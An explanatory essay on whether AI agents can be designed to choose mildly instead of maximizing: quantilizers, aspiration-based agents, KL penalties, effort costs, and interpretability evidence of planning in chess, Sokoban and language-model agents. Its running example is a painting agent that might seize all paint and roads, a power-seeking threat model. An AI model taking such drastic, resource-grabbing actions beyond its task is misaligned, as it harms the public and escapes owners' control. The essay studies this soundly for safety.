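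The project's algorithm is meant to avoid such gambles by working one step at a time. It first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals the agent could achieve from each state, and any target between them is achievable. At each step the agent picks two candidate actions, one that aims at or below the target and one that aims at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the average of the two aims equals the target. It then adjusts the target for the next step. If the agent's model of the world is correct, this guarantees that the expected total matches the target.

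The guarantee leaves open which two candidates to pick, and rules meant to make that choice moderate can still lead to extreme actions. Suppose an agent must end the week with exactly fourteen apples, and can harvest or eat at most six a day. If it tries to keep its target near the middle of what it can still achieve, it harvests the maximum on the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's change small, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest two, six and six. SatisfIA concludes that an agent shouldn't strictly minimize any such measure, and suggests choosing at random, with more weight on actions that score better.

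*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A shopper's aspiration might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. Our painter's owner could use this method to require that expected effort be at most 2 units. Seizing the roads takes 500 units, so the painter could then do it in at most 0.4% of jobs.

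A critic can describe this agent as maximizing the negative of the distance between its expected success and the interval, but that objective isn't the expected value of any utility function. Seizing the roads and leaving the car alone both miss the interval, while a gamble between them with the right odds hits it and so scores higher than either option. A gamble's expected utility can't be higher than that of both its options.

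Rewriting these agents as maximizers also does little to predict what they will do. Maximizing typically narrows the choice to a single policy or a few equivalent ones. But SatisfIA points out that requiring an exact expected value usually removes only one dimension from the space of policies, and requiring a value within an interval removes none. Safety therefore depends on which of the many remaining policies the agent chooses.

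### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer. The agent ranks its options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

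With *q* = 0.1, plan 5 fills 0.0001 of the best tenth and plan 4 fills 0.0099. Plan 3 supplies the remaining 0.09. Dividing by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities:

| Plan | Base probability | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the car | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2. One coat | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3. Two coats and a check | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 4. Robot guard | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 5. Paint supply and roads | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

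The same probabilities solve a maximization problem:

maximize Σ *P*(*a*)*U*(*a*), with *P*(*a*) ≤ *b*(*a*)/*q* for every plan.

To see why, suppose a solution gave some probability to a plan while a better plan was still below its cap. Moving a little of that probability to the better plan would raise expected utility without breaking any cap, so the original assignment wasn't a solution. The agent must therefore follow the quantilizer's rule and fill the best plan to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

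So a quantilizer maximizes expected utility, subject to caps on the probability it gives each plan. Without the caps, it would choose plan 5 every time. The caps still allow plan 5 with probability up to 0.001, so they aren't equivalent to removing plans from the list.

A critic could almost get rid of the caps by adjusting the utilities. Subtracting 0.00999 from the utility of plan 5 and 0.009 from that of plan 4 makes plans 3, 4 and 5 worth 0.99 each. The quantilizer's mixture maximizes this adjusted utility, but so does seizing the roads every time. The adjusted utility doesn't specify the proportions 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, which were the point of the design.

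The quantilizer also resembles a maximizer that considers only a few plans. Suppose a painter draws ten plans from the base distribution and takes the best. It seizes the roads with probability 0.001, builds the robot with probability 0.095, applies two coats with probability 0.797, and applies one coat almost all the rest of the time. No plan can be chosen more than ten times as often as it comes up in the base distribution, so this painter obeys the same caps as the quantilizer. Its expected success is 0.987, slightly lower than the quantilizer's 0.991.

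### An adversary that hides costs

To see what could justify the caps, suppose the painter's score *U* omits a hidden cost *c*(*a*) that can't be negative, so the true value of a plan *a* is *U*(*a*) − *c*(*a*). The painter knows only that ordinary behavior is fairly harmless, meaning that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most *k*. An adversary sees the painter's probabilities and then assigns the costs to do as much damage as possible.

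The adversary does best by putting the entire cost on one plan. If it chooses plan *a*, the limit on the average allows a cost of *k*/*b*(*a*), so the painter's expected cost is *P*(*a*) × *k*/*b*(*a*). The adversary therefore picks the plan whose probability the painter has raised by the largest factor over the base distribution. If that factor is *t*, the painter is guaranteed only its expected utility minus *kt*.

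For any given *t*, the painter wants the highest expected utility it can get without raising any plan's probability more than *t* times. That is the quantilizer's problem again, with *q* = 1/*t*. The best reply to this adversary is therefore always a quantilizer, and the size of *k* determines which one. With *k* = 0.001, the five plans give:

| *q* | Expected success | Worst hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
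|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base distribution) | 0.768 | 0.001 | 0.767 |
| 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.010 | 0.981 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.899 |
| 0.0001 (always plan 5) | 1.000 | 10 | −9.0 |

The best choice is *q* = 0.2, and it stays the best for every *k* between about 0.00009 and 0.008, because the first fivefold increase drops the two least successful plans and further increases add almost nothing. In this example, *q* = 0.1 is never the single best choice.

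On this reading the quantilizer maximizes its *worst-case* value, which is not an expected utility. With *k* = 0.001, always choosing two coats and a check guarantees 0.9847, while the 0.2-quantilizer's mixture guarantees 0.9855. The mixture beats every fixed plan because random choice leaves the adversary no single plan to target. Under expected utility, no mixture can beat every fixed plan.

The argument depends on its two assumptions about the costs. If ordinary painters often do terrible damage that ordinary good luck cancels out, *k* is large and the guarantee is useless. MIRI warned that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions usually have very high or very low expected utility, or when a quantilizer plays the same game repeatedly.

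### Paying to depart from ordinary behavior

A designer could charge the agent for departing from the base distribution instead of imposing caps. The usual measure of the departure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL(*P*‖*b*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*b*(*a*)),

which is zero when *P* and *b* are the same and positive otherwise. The agent maximizes

*J*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − *τ* KL(*P*‖*b*),

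where *τ*, often called the temperature, is the price of one unit of divergence. This objective is in wide use. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) identifies it both in training on human preferences and in training on answers that a program can check. In those cases, the base distribution is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training.

We can find the best *P* by rearranging, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does line by line. Putting everything into one sum gives

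*J*(*P*) = −*τ* Σ *P*(*a*) ln[*P*(*a*) / (*b*(*a*)*e*<sup>*U*(*a*)/*τ*</sup>)].

The expression *b*(*a*)*e*<sup>*U*(*a*)/*τ*</sup> isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let *Z* be its sum over all plans, and let *P*\*(*a*) = *b*(*a*)*e*<sup>*U*(*a*)/*τ*</sup>/*Z*. Then

*J*(*P*) = *τ* ln *Z* − *τ* KL(*P*‖*P*\*).

The first term doesn't depend on *P*, and the second is at most zero. The agent therefore does best by setting *P* equal to *P*\*, which means choosing each plan in proportion to its base probability times *e*<sup>*U*/*τ*</sup>. For the five plans, this gives:

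| *τ* | One coat | Two coats | Robot | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.315 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.842 | 0.108 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.971 | 0.026 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

At *τ* = 0.01 this painter behaves much like the 0.1-quantilizer, but an error in the plans' values can make the two behave very differently. Suppose a bug makes both painters value plan 5 at 2 instead of 0.99999. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, where plan 5 was already at the top, so it still seizes the roads once in a thousand jobs. The bug multiplies the penalized painter's weight on plan 5 by about *e*<sup>100</sup>, so that painter seizes the roads practically every time.

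It's tempting to say that this painter is an ordinary maximizer with a distaste for unusual plans. We can test that by splitting the penalty in two:

*J*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*a*)[*U*(*a*) + *τ* ln *b*(*a*)] + *τ* × entropy of *P*,

where entropy measures how spread out the agent's choices are. The sum is an expected utility, with a charge for each plan's rarity. An agent that maximized only that part at *τ* = 0.01 would apply two coats and a check every time, for a value of 0.973. The entropy term is what makes the actual agent randomize, and with it the mixture in the table reaches 0.975. Calling the agent a maximizer with a distaste for rare plans therefore predicts a fixed choice, which is wrong.

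*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues for a description without maximization. Bayesian inference multiplies prior probabilities by the strength of new evidence. Here *b* is the prior, *e*<sup>*U*/*τ*</sup> is the strength of the evidence, and *P*\* is the result. The last formula for *J* fits both descriptions, since maximizing *J* is the same as matching *P*\* as closely as possible. Calling the painter a disguised maximizer therefore implies the same behavior as calling it an imitator of *P*\*.

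According to *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), an agent with this penalty, too, hedges against an adversary, which subtracts *τ* ln(*P*(*a*)/*b*(*a*)) from the reward for each action. This lowers the reward for plans the agent takes more often than usual and raises it for the rest. At *τ* = 0.01, the adversary subtracts about 0.025 from the reward for seizing the roads and 0.015 from the reward for two coats, and adds 0.025 to the reward for one coat. Every plan, including leaving the car alone, is then worth 0.975, so even an expected-utility maximizer could choose among them at random.

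### Paying for effort

Divergence from a base distribution can also represent the amount of thinking behind a choice. An agent that acts on its first idea draws from *b*. To find plan 5 by drawing at random from *b*, it would need 10,000 draws on average, and the divergence of "always plan 5" from *b* is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, develop this idea with mathematics from statistical physics, and recover ordinary expected-utility maximization when computation carries no penalty. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) derives the trade-off between utility and processing from axioms about choice. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the result as a curve showing the highest expected utility an agent can reach with each amount of processing.

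The simplest cost-counting agent charges for effort directly. It takes the plan with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − *λ* × effort(*a*).

At *λ* = 0.001, the four active plans score 0.949, 0.988, 0.979 and 0.500, so the painter applies two coats and checks the result. At *λ* = 0.000001, the penalty for seizing the roads is only 0.0005, and that plan scores highest. To find the values of *λ* at which the best plan changes, we divide each plan's extra success over the previous plan by its extra effort. Going from the robot to the roads, for example, adds about 0.0000021 in success per unit of effort, so the painter switches to seizing the roads when *λ* falls below that value.

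| Price of a unit of effort, *λ* | Plan |
|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Leave the car |
| 0.04 to 0.95 | One coat |
| 0.0005 to 0.04 | Two coats and a check |
| 0.0000021 to 0.0005 | Robot guard |
| Below 0.0000021 | Paint supply and roads |

This agent is already designed as an expected-utility maximizer, so writing it as one loses nothing. Its utility function gives 1 for a pink car, minus *λ* for each unit of effort. Any restraint it shows comes from that penalty, and the designer has to set *λ* correctly.

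### Deciding how long to decide

Effort in that formula means the work of carrying out a plan. Choosing a plan takes work too, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald dealt with this around 1990 in their theory of *rational metareasoning*. They treated each computation as an action. A computation is useful only if it might change what the agent does, so its value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the utility lost to the time it takes. The agent keeps computing while that value is positive, then acts.

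Suppose a painter knows that one coat is worth 0.949, after subtracting effort. It thinks two coats are equally likely to be worth 0.988 or, if the paint tends to run, 0.900. Two coats are therefore worth 0.944 on average, so without further thought the painter would apply one. If it works out how the paint behaves, half the time it will discover that two coats are better and get 0.988. The other half it will stay with one coat and get 0.949. The average is 0.9685, an improvement of 0.0195. The painter should do the calculation if the effort of doing it subtracts less than that.

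But the painter had to calculate whether the calculation was worth doing. That took time too, and perhaps it should first have worked out whether that time was worth spending. The philosophers David Schmidtz and Alex Michalos have used such regresses to argue that a perfectly optimized decision is impossible. In Michalos's version, the best option has to come from the best set of options to consider, and choosing that set is another decision to optimize.

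*We Are Optimizers* replies that satisficing has the same problem, because a satisfactory option has to come from a satisfactory set, and so on. People avoid this by not deliberating at some level. Someone choosing shoes for a party considers the shoes they own and never asks whether that was the right set to consider. This seems correct, and it is roughly how Russell and Wefald made their theory usable. Their agents estimated the value of a computation with approximations that took little computation, such as assuming they would act immediately afterward, and didn't try to optimize those approximations.

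The paper also makes the bolder claim that stopping an endless chain of improvements at any point is optimal because no stopping point is best. Its example is a seller who receives an endless series of offers, each 20% higher than the last. But the tenth offer is more than five times the first, so the two can't be equally good places to stop. If there is no best offer, no seller in this market is optimizing, and calling every possible choice optimal is as uninformative as a uniform utility function.

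This means that a real metareasoning agent follows a fixed rule at the top level of its thinking. It approximately maximizes success minus a penalty for effort and thought, but it doesn't maximize anything when it decides how to approximate. Russell and Devika Subramanian later proposed having the designer look for the program that performs best on a given machine, which moves the regress from the agent to the designer.

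### Instrumental and genuine satisficing

The metareasoning painter is an instrumental satisficer, like the house seller who stops early to save time. The philosopher Michael Slote defends genuine satisficers, who may turn down a better option even when it would take no extra time, effort or money.

*We Are Optimizers* tests the idea on a seller called Moe, in what Schmidtz calls a *static* context, where the best option is already available. Moe has five offers, each 20% above the one before. He can accept any of them without losing time, and he cares only about the price. Can it be rational to take the fourth? The usual objection is that whatever makes the fourth offer attractive makes the fifth more attractive. Slote answers that someone who regards moderation as a virtue can reasonably be content with less, even if the choice can't be justified to people who don't share that belief. The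 paper objects that anything a person happens to find reasonable would then count as rational.

Other defenders of genuine satisficing appeal to cases. Patricia Greenspan is enjoying a holiday on the Italian Riviera when someone offers her Rome, where she would be happier, but she is content to stay. *We Are Optimizers* reinterprets her as an optimizer. Suppose a day in Rome is worth 12 units, a day on the Riviera is worth 10, and she has seven days left. Going to Rome would take one day of travel and subtract 2 units for the hassle. Rome would then give her 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units and the Riviera 7 × 10 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying.

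The arithmetic is right, but the paper picked numbers that make Greenspan's choice optimal after she had made it, as one can for any behavior. The paper notes that one more or one fewer unit of hassle would change the result, and concludes that satisficing and optimizing differ in the reasoning behind a choice, not in the option chosen. If so, the numbers can show only that an optimizer could have made the same choice, not that Greenspan was optimizing.

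Some satisficers maximize something that matters. Barry Schwartz and colleagues recommend *robust satisficing* when nobody can estimate the probabilities, which means choosing the option that stays acceptable under the widest range of circumstances. Their example is a future biology student who picks Brown University over Swarthmore College because Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one. As *We Are Optimizers* reports, Moshe Sniedovich showed that this is a form of optimizing against the worst case. Robust satisficing would be a bad rule for our painter, because the plan that keeps the car pink under the widest range of circumstances is to control the paint and the roads.

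### Which designs maximize an expected utility

The designs differ in whether choosing at random can be strictly better than every fixed plan. It can't be for an expected-utility maximizer, so an agent that does strictly better by randomizing isn't maximizing an expected utility.

| Design | What it maximizes | Can randomizing strictly help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-counting agent | Expected success minus the price of effort | No |
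| Agent penalized for divergence | Expected utility minus a curved function of its probabilities | Yes |
| Quantilizer | Expected utility under caps, or worst-case value | Yes |
| Aspiration-based agent | Nothing beyond meeting its constraint | Yes, if no single plan meets it |
| Satisficer | Nothing beyond meeting its constraint | No |

The satisficer never gains from tossing a coin, yet min(expected utility, 0.95) still breaks independence, so the test can reveal violations of independence but can't rule them out. For the two designs that only obey a constraint, a critic can always supply a utility function that is highest wherever the constraint holds, but that function doesn't determine which permitted plan the agent takes.

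We can't judge how dangerous an agent is from its place in this table. The cost-counting agent is the only plain expected-utility maximizer of the five, and at *λ* = 0.001 it never seizes the roads. The 0.1-quantilizer seizes them once in a thousand jobs. The satisficer seizes them every time if that plan comes first on its list.

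## Judging mildness by how the agent chooses

Jobst Heitzig, who leads the SatisfIA project, plans to build non-optimizing agents. A commenter objected that a utility function can describe the goal of any agent that refuses to trade in circles, so it makes more sense to ask which function the agent maximizes than to say it maximizes nothing. Heitzig accepted that every deterministic program gives the same outputs as some maximizer, but denied that this makes every program a maximizer.

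Heitzig replied that maximization is an activity in which something starts with a function and searches for its maximum, whose location is known only after the search. The critic instead starts with a program *P* and then writes an indicator function, like Shah's, that *P*'s outputs maximize. Another program could produce the same outputs by searching for that maximum, which would make it functionally equivalent to *P*, but *P* itself never did the search. Similarly, the process that produced a learned policy may never have searched for the maximum of the reward function that a critic infers from the policy.

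We can therefore call an agent a maximizer if it chooses by searching for the maximum of some function. Suppose two painters both apply one coat. The first runs a program that consists of the instruction "apply one coat". The second scores all five plans by success minus a penalty for effort, finds that one coat scores highest, and applies it. Only the second painter is a maximizer, although nobody watching the garage could tell the two apart.

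The commenter also asked about a paperclip maximizer that pauses for one second in every hundred. The pauses make no difference under this criterion, because the agent still searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips the rest of the time. That seems right, since the pauses wouldn't make anyone feel safer.

Another commenter called maximization a red herring, arguing that the danger comes from highly competent agents whose goals differ from ours, since resources help with any goal. Heitzig agreed that power would be useful to many non-maximizers too, but he had yet to see a formal argument that they would be as likely to seek it. The car painter example partly supports both views, because a satisficer may seize the roads every time but a quantilizer rarely does.

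### High scores and highest scores

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known structural definition. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm and the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

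Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick arguably has a *behavioral objective*, the objective its behavior appears to optimize. But a brick's behavioral objective may be just a trivial function read off what the brick does, and they consider it neither interesting nor useful to know that the brick optimizes it. They contrast the behavioral objective with the objective an optimizer actually uses in its search.

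Their definition is broader than the structural criterion, because an optimizer only has to look for options that score *high*. A quantilizer that ranks its plans and keeps the best tenth is an optimizer in their sense, but it isn't a maximizer, because it then picks at random from that tenth. A satisficer that checks plans one by one against a threshold of 0.95 arguably counts as an optimizer too. The definition helps identify systems that could come up with a plan like seizing the roads, but it can't separate mild searchers from maximizers.

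Neither definition is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is, and lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases. Hubinger and colleagues expect systems that search to have coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

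### A table copied from a maximizer

Suppose an engineer runs the maximizer of success in every situation a painter could meet, writes down each choice, and installs the list in a new machine. The machine looks up its situation and takes the action listed for it. It seizes the roads whenever the original would, and builds the robot if someone has blocked the roads. But because it doesn't search through plans, it isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one, and it isn't a maximizer either if we look only inside the machine.

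One response is that nobody could build such a table. If the painter has to react to 50 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, the table needs 2<sup>50</sup> rows, or about a quadrillion. So a real system that acts well in that many situations must compute its choices. But it might compute them with a compact set of rules that reproduces most of the table, and following rules isn't searching either.

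Another response is that a different machine had already produced every row of the table by searching for a maximum. Heitzig's statement of the problem allows for this, because he worries about behavior that the agent *or its learning algorithm* chose by maximizing an objective.

However, if we count earlier searches, we also include almost every trained neural network, since training adjusts a network to improve its score on some objective. Suppose developers train a painter to imitate the ordinary, trusted chooser from the five-plan table. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to that person's choices. If training works perfectly, the network picks each plan as often as that person does. The painter is then as mild as the person it copies, even though a maximizing process produced it.

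Hubinger and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the two kinds of search different names. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and the trained network is a *mesa-optimizer* only if it runs a search of its own. They loosely compare training to evolution, which selected both plants and humans for passing on their genes. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and those goals usually don't include spreading genes. So knowing what developers trained a network to do doesn't tell us whether it searches, or for what.

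### Modest painters that still take a maximum

Some full maximizers are harmless. A painter that searches all five plans for the one that takes the least effort will always leave the car alone, so the car never gets painted but the town is safe.

The agent that penalizes effort also chooses by maximizing, so it fails the structural test of mildness even with a penalty of 0.001 per unit of effort, where it just applies two coats and checks the result. This makes the test look too strict.

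But it matters that a search produced those two coats. Suppose someone mistakenly enters the effort of seizing the roads as 5 units instead of 500. That plan now scores 0.99999 − 0.005 = 0.99499, which beats 0.988 for two coats and a check, so the cost-counting painter seizes the roads. The same error has no effect on a painter programmed simply to apply two coats and check them. A search for a maximum tends to pick plans whose scores are much too high, and the more plans it covers, the more likely it is to find one. The structural criterion therefore identifies agents whose good behavior depends on having the right numbers, though not which agents do harm.

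### Looking ahead in chess

We can apply the criterion to a hand-written agent by reading its program. Applying it to a trained network is harder, because researchers have to work out what the network computes from millions of numbers. Chess is a convenient test case because we know what search looks like there.

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. It normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations and plays the move it has explored most. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network alone picks a move in a single pass, without trying out any continuations, and still has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

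They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In their main method, *activation patching*, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the internal values, or *activations*, for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network became much less confident in the right move, it had been using information stored at that square.

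The square where the player's *next* move would land was unusually important. (Jenner and colleagues call this the third move because they count the opponent's reply as the second.) Patching that square in one of the middle layers cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 unrelated squares had an average effect of only 0.55. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small model that reads information from activations, to predict that later move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

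So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. This is look-ahead but not yet search, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal continuations. Disrupting the first move of one line made the network favor the other, and disrupting a later move in that line often did too. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players, though the evidence weakens with distance. These results look much more like weighing alternatives, but Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

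### Right answers that the network discards

Even if a network does search, something other than the search may determine its choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would have played if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. They call these *forgotten puzzles*, and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

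The network still looked ahead in these positions. Patching and probes gave much the same pattern as in puzzles the network solves, with somewhat smaller effects. But the late layers favored safe moves, and most of the discarded solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce this preference, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles.

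The network can also estimate who will win from any position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. An agent that picked the move with the highest estimate would have played the correct move, though it would have had to run the network again for each candidate. So, at least for these positions, we shouldn't infer from the look-ahead inside the network that it chose its move by searching for the best outcome.

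The late layers improve the network's play overall. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, and the full network rated about 600 points higher than the version that stopped one layer earlier. Safe moves are usually good, and the puzzles are unusual positions. The network loosely resembles a mild design that combines planning with a pull toward ordinary behavior, although nobody intended this and the pull sometimes makes the network miss a forced win.

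The 2026 post *Chess bots do not have goals* states a contrary view in its title. Leela's training gives this view some support, because developers trained its network to reproduce how often the tree search tried each move. The network may therefore have more in common with the table copied from a maximizer than with the maximizer. The view is harder to apply to the complete engine, which explicitly searches for moves with good predicted results. But the engine searches only through legal chess moves, so even if it is a maximizer, its options include nothing like plan 5.

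### A planner that takes the first route it completes

Researchers have found more complete evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers used probes to predict from the network's activations which way the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps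 before acting, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan. In some levels, the agent started on a shorter route and switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent toward the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered. Similar alterations to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Random alterations of similar size worked in 4% to 34%. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mostly of examples.

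*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the algorithm from the weights of a similar network. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers, one number per square of the board. A high number in one of the "right" grids means a box on that square will get pushed right. Erasing what the 59 plan-carrying grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%.

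The planning works roughly like this:

- The network marks the beginnings of routes next to boxes and targets.
- It extends these fragments a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

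Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a real mesa-optimizer, but it's less clear that it is a maximizer. In training, each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so a maximizer of that reward would compare the lengths of routes. The numbers in the grids don't reflect length. The agent usually takes short routes because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The agent is close to a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option it finds.

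The structural criterion also has a trivial version. If picking the larger of two numbers counts as maximizing, then the Sokoban network maximizes when it lets the stronger route suppress the weaker one, but so does any network that outputs its most probable action, including a painter that learned to apply one coat by imitation. To avoid this, we have to require that the function being maximized scores options by what they would lead to. Whether the Sokoban agent qualifies then depends on how we interpret the numbers in its grids, and researchers who have read its weights could still disagree about that.

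### Maps and plans in a language model

The evidence for language models is thinner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes presented as text. A probe reconstructed a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, with about 70% of the cells correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the map, which suggests that the model was often moving sensibly toward a goal whose location it had slightly wrong. Some of that agreement must be luck, because in an open room with the goal diagonally across from the agent, two of the four possible moves are optimal.

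The researchers also tried to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time after it. Predicting all of the first five moves was much harder. The best result was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

This shows that the model has information about the maze and some of its future moves, but the link between this information and its choices is weak. In preliminary tests, copying activations from an altered maze changed the model's moves only when done in every layer at once. None of these results shows that the model compares routes. It might compare them in its written reasoning, where a search could extend over many passes through the network. In that case, probing the activations at a few points would miss most of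 the search.

### From behavior to a world model

If looking inside a system is this difficult, it would help to infer its structure from its behavior. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, infers that agents with general enough abilities contain a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that can't observe everything and to cases that involve chance.

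An agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose a painter is good at pursuing whatever goal its owner sets, and the owner lets it choose between two goals, having the paint dry by noon or drawing a red ball from an urn. If it picks the urn when 70% of the balls are red and the paint when only 60% are, its choices imply that it thinks the paint has between a 60% and 70% chance of drying in time. By offering enough choices like this, the owner could recover many of the painter's predictions without inspecting its internals.

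However, the table copied from a maximizer would give the same answers. It contains a world model only in the sense that someone can extract one from it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is surprisingly ambiguous, and that we can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world. An observer can therefore repeat the trick used with utility functions, inferring a world model from an agent's behavior and then attributing it to the agent's internal workings.

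An agent can have even an explicit world model without searching for a maximum. The success column in the five-plan table is a small world model, because it lists how likely each plan is to leave the car pink. The maximizer, the satisficer and the quantilizer all use that column, but only the maximizer always takes the plan with the highest number. So if we discover that a system can predict what would happen if it seized the roads, we still have to find out how it uses that prediction when it chooses a plan.

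## Judging mildness by what the agent would do in other circumstances

We can learn how an agent uses its predictions by changing its options and watching what it does. Under the counterfactual criterion, a painter is mild only if it would stay mild with other options, other tools or another task. This gives sensible answers in two cases that caused trouble earlier. The table copied from a maximizer is no milder than the original, because it makes the same choices in every situation, and the maximizer that looks mild only because it has no trucks does not count as mild.

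### One ranking for many menus

Economists call the set of options available to an agent on a given occasion a *menu*. A critic can explain a single choice with almost any utility function. But if the agent chooses from many menus, and each option must have the same utility in all of them, most patterns of choice don't fit any utility function.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, count 24 ways an agent can choose from the menus when there are three options. Only six of them match a ranking of the options. For the five ways of painting a car, the same kind of count gives about 310 billion patterns, of which 120 match a ranking. These figures leave out ties, because an agent that is indifferent between all the options could choose anything.

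The economist Amartya Sen named two conditions that identify the patterns that fit. *Property α* requires that if an agent chooses an option from a menu, it also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. A painter that picks one coat out of all five plans must still pick one coat after we remove the robot and the roads. *Property β* applies to agents that may find several options acceptable. It requires that if two options are acceptable in one menu, either both or neither are acceptable in any menu that adds options to it.

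When the agent always picks exactly one option from a finite set, property α is enough by itself to guarantee that some ranking explains its choices. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by building the ranking. We offer the agent every option and rank its choice first, then remove that option, offer the rest, and so on. With five plans, this takes four choices. There are 26 menus with at least two plans, so if property α holds, we can predict the agent's choices from the other 22.

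But an agent that breaks property α isn't necessarily mild. Suppose a painter orders its plans by effort and always picks the middle one. From all five plans, it picks two coats and a check. If we remove the two easiest plans, it builds the robot, although the plan it picked before is still available. No ranking of the plans fits these choices. Yet anyone can make the painter choose a drastic plan by adding enough of them to the list, even though its rule sounds moderate.

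People break the condition too. In an online experiment that Osborne and Rubinstein report, about 1,300 people chose between two cameras, and 52% took camera B. When the menu also included camera C, which had a lower rating and fewer megapixels than B, the share taking B rose to 68%.

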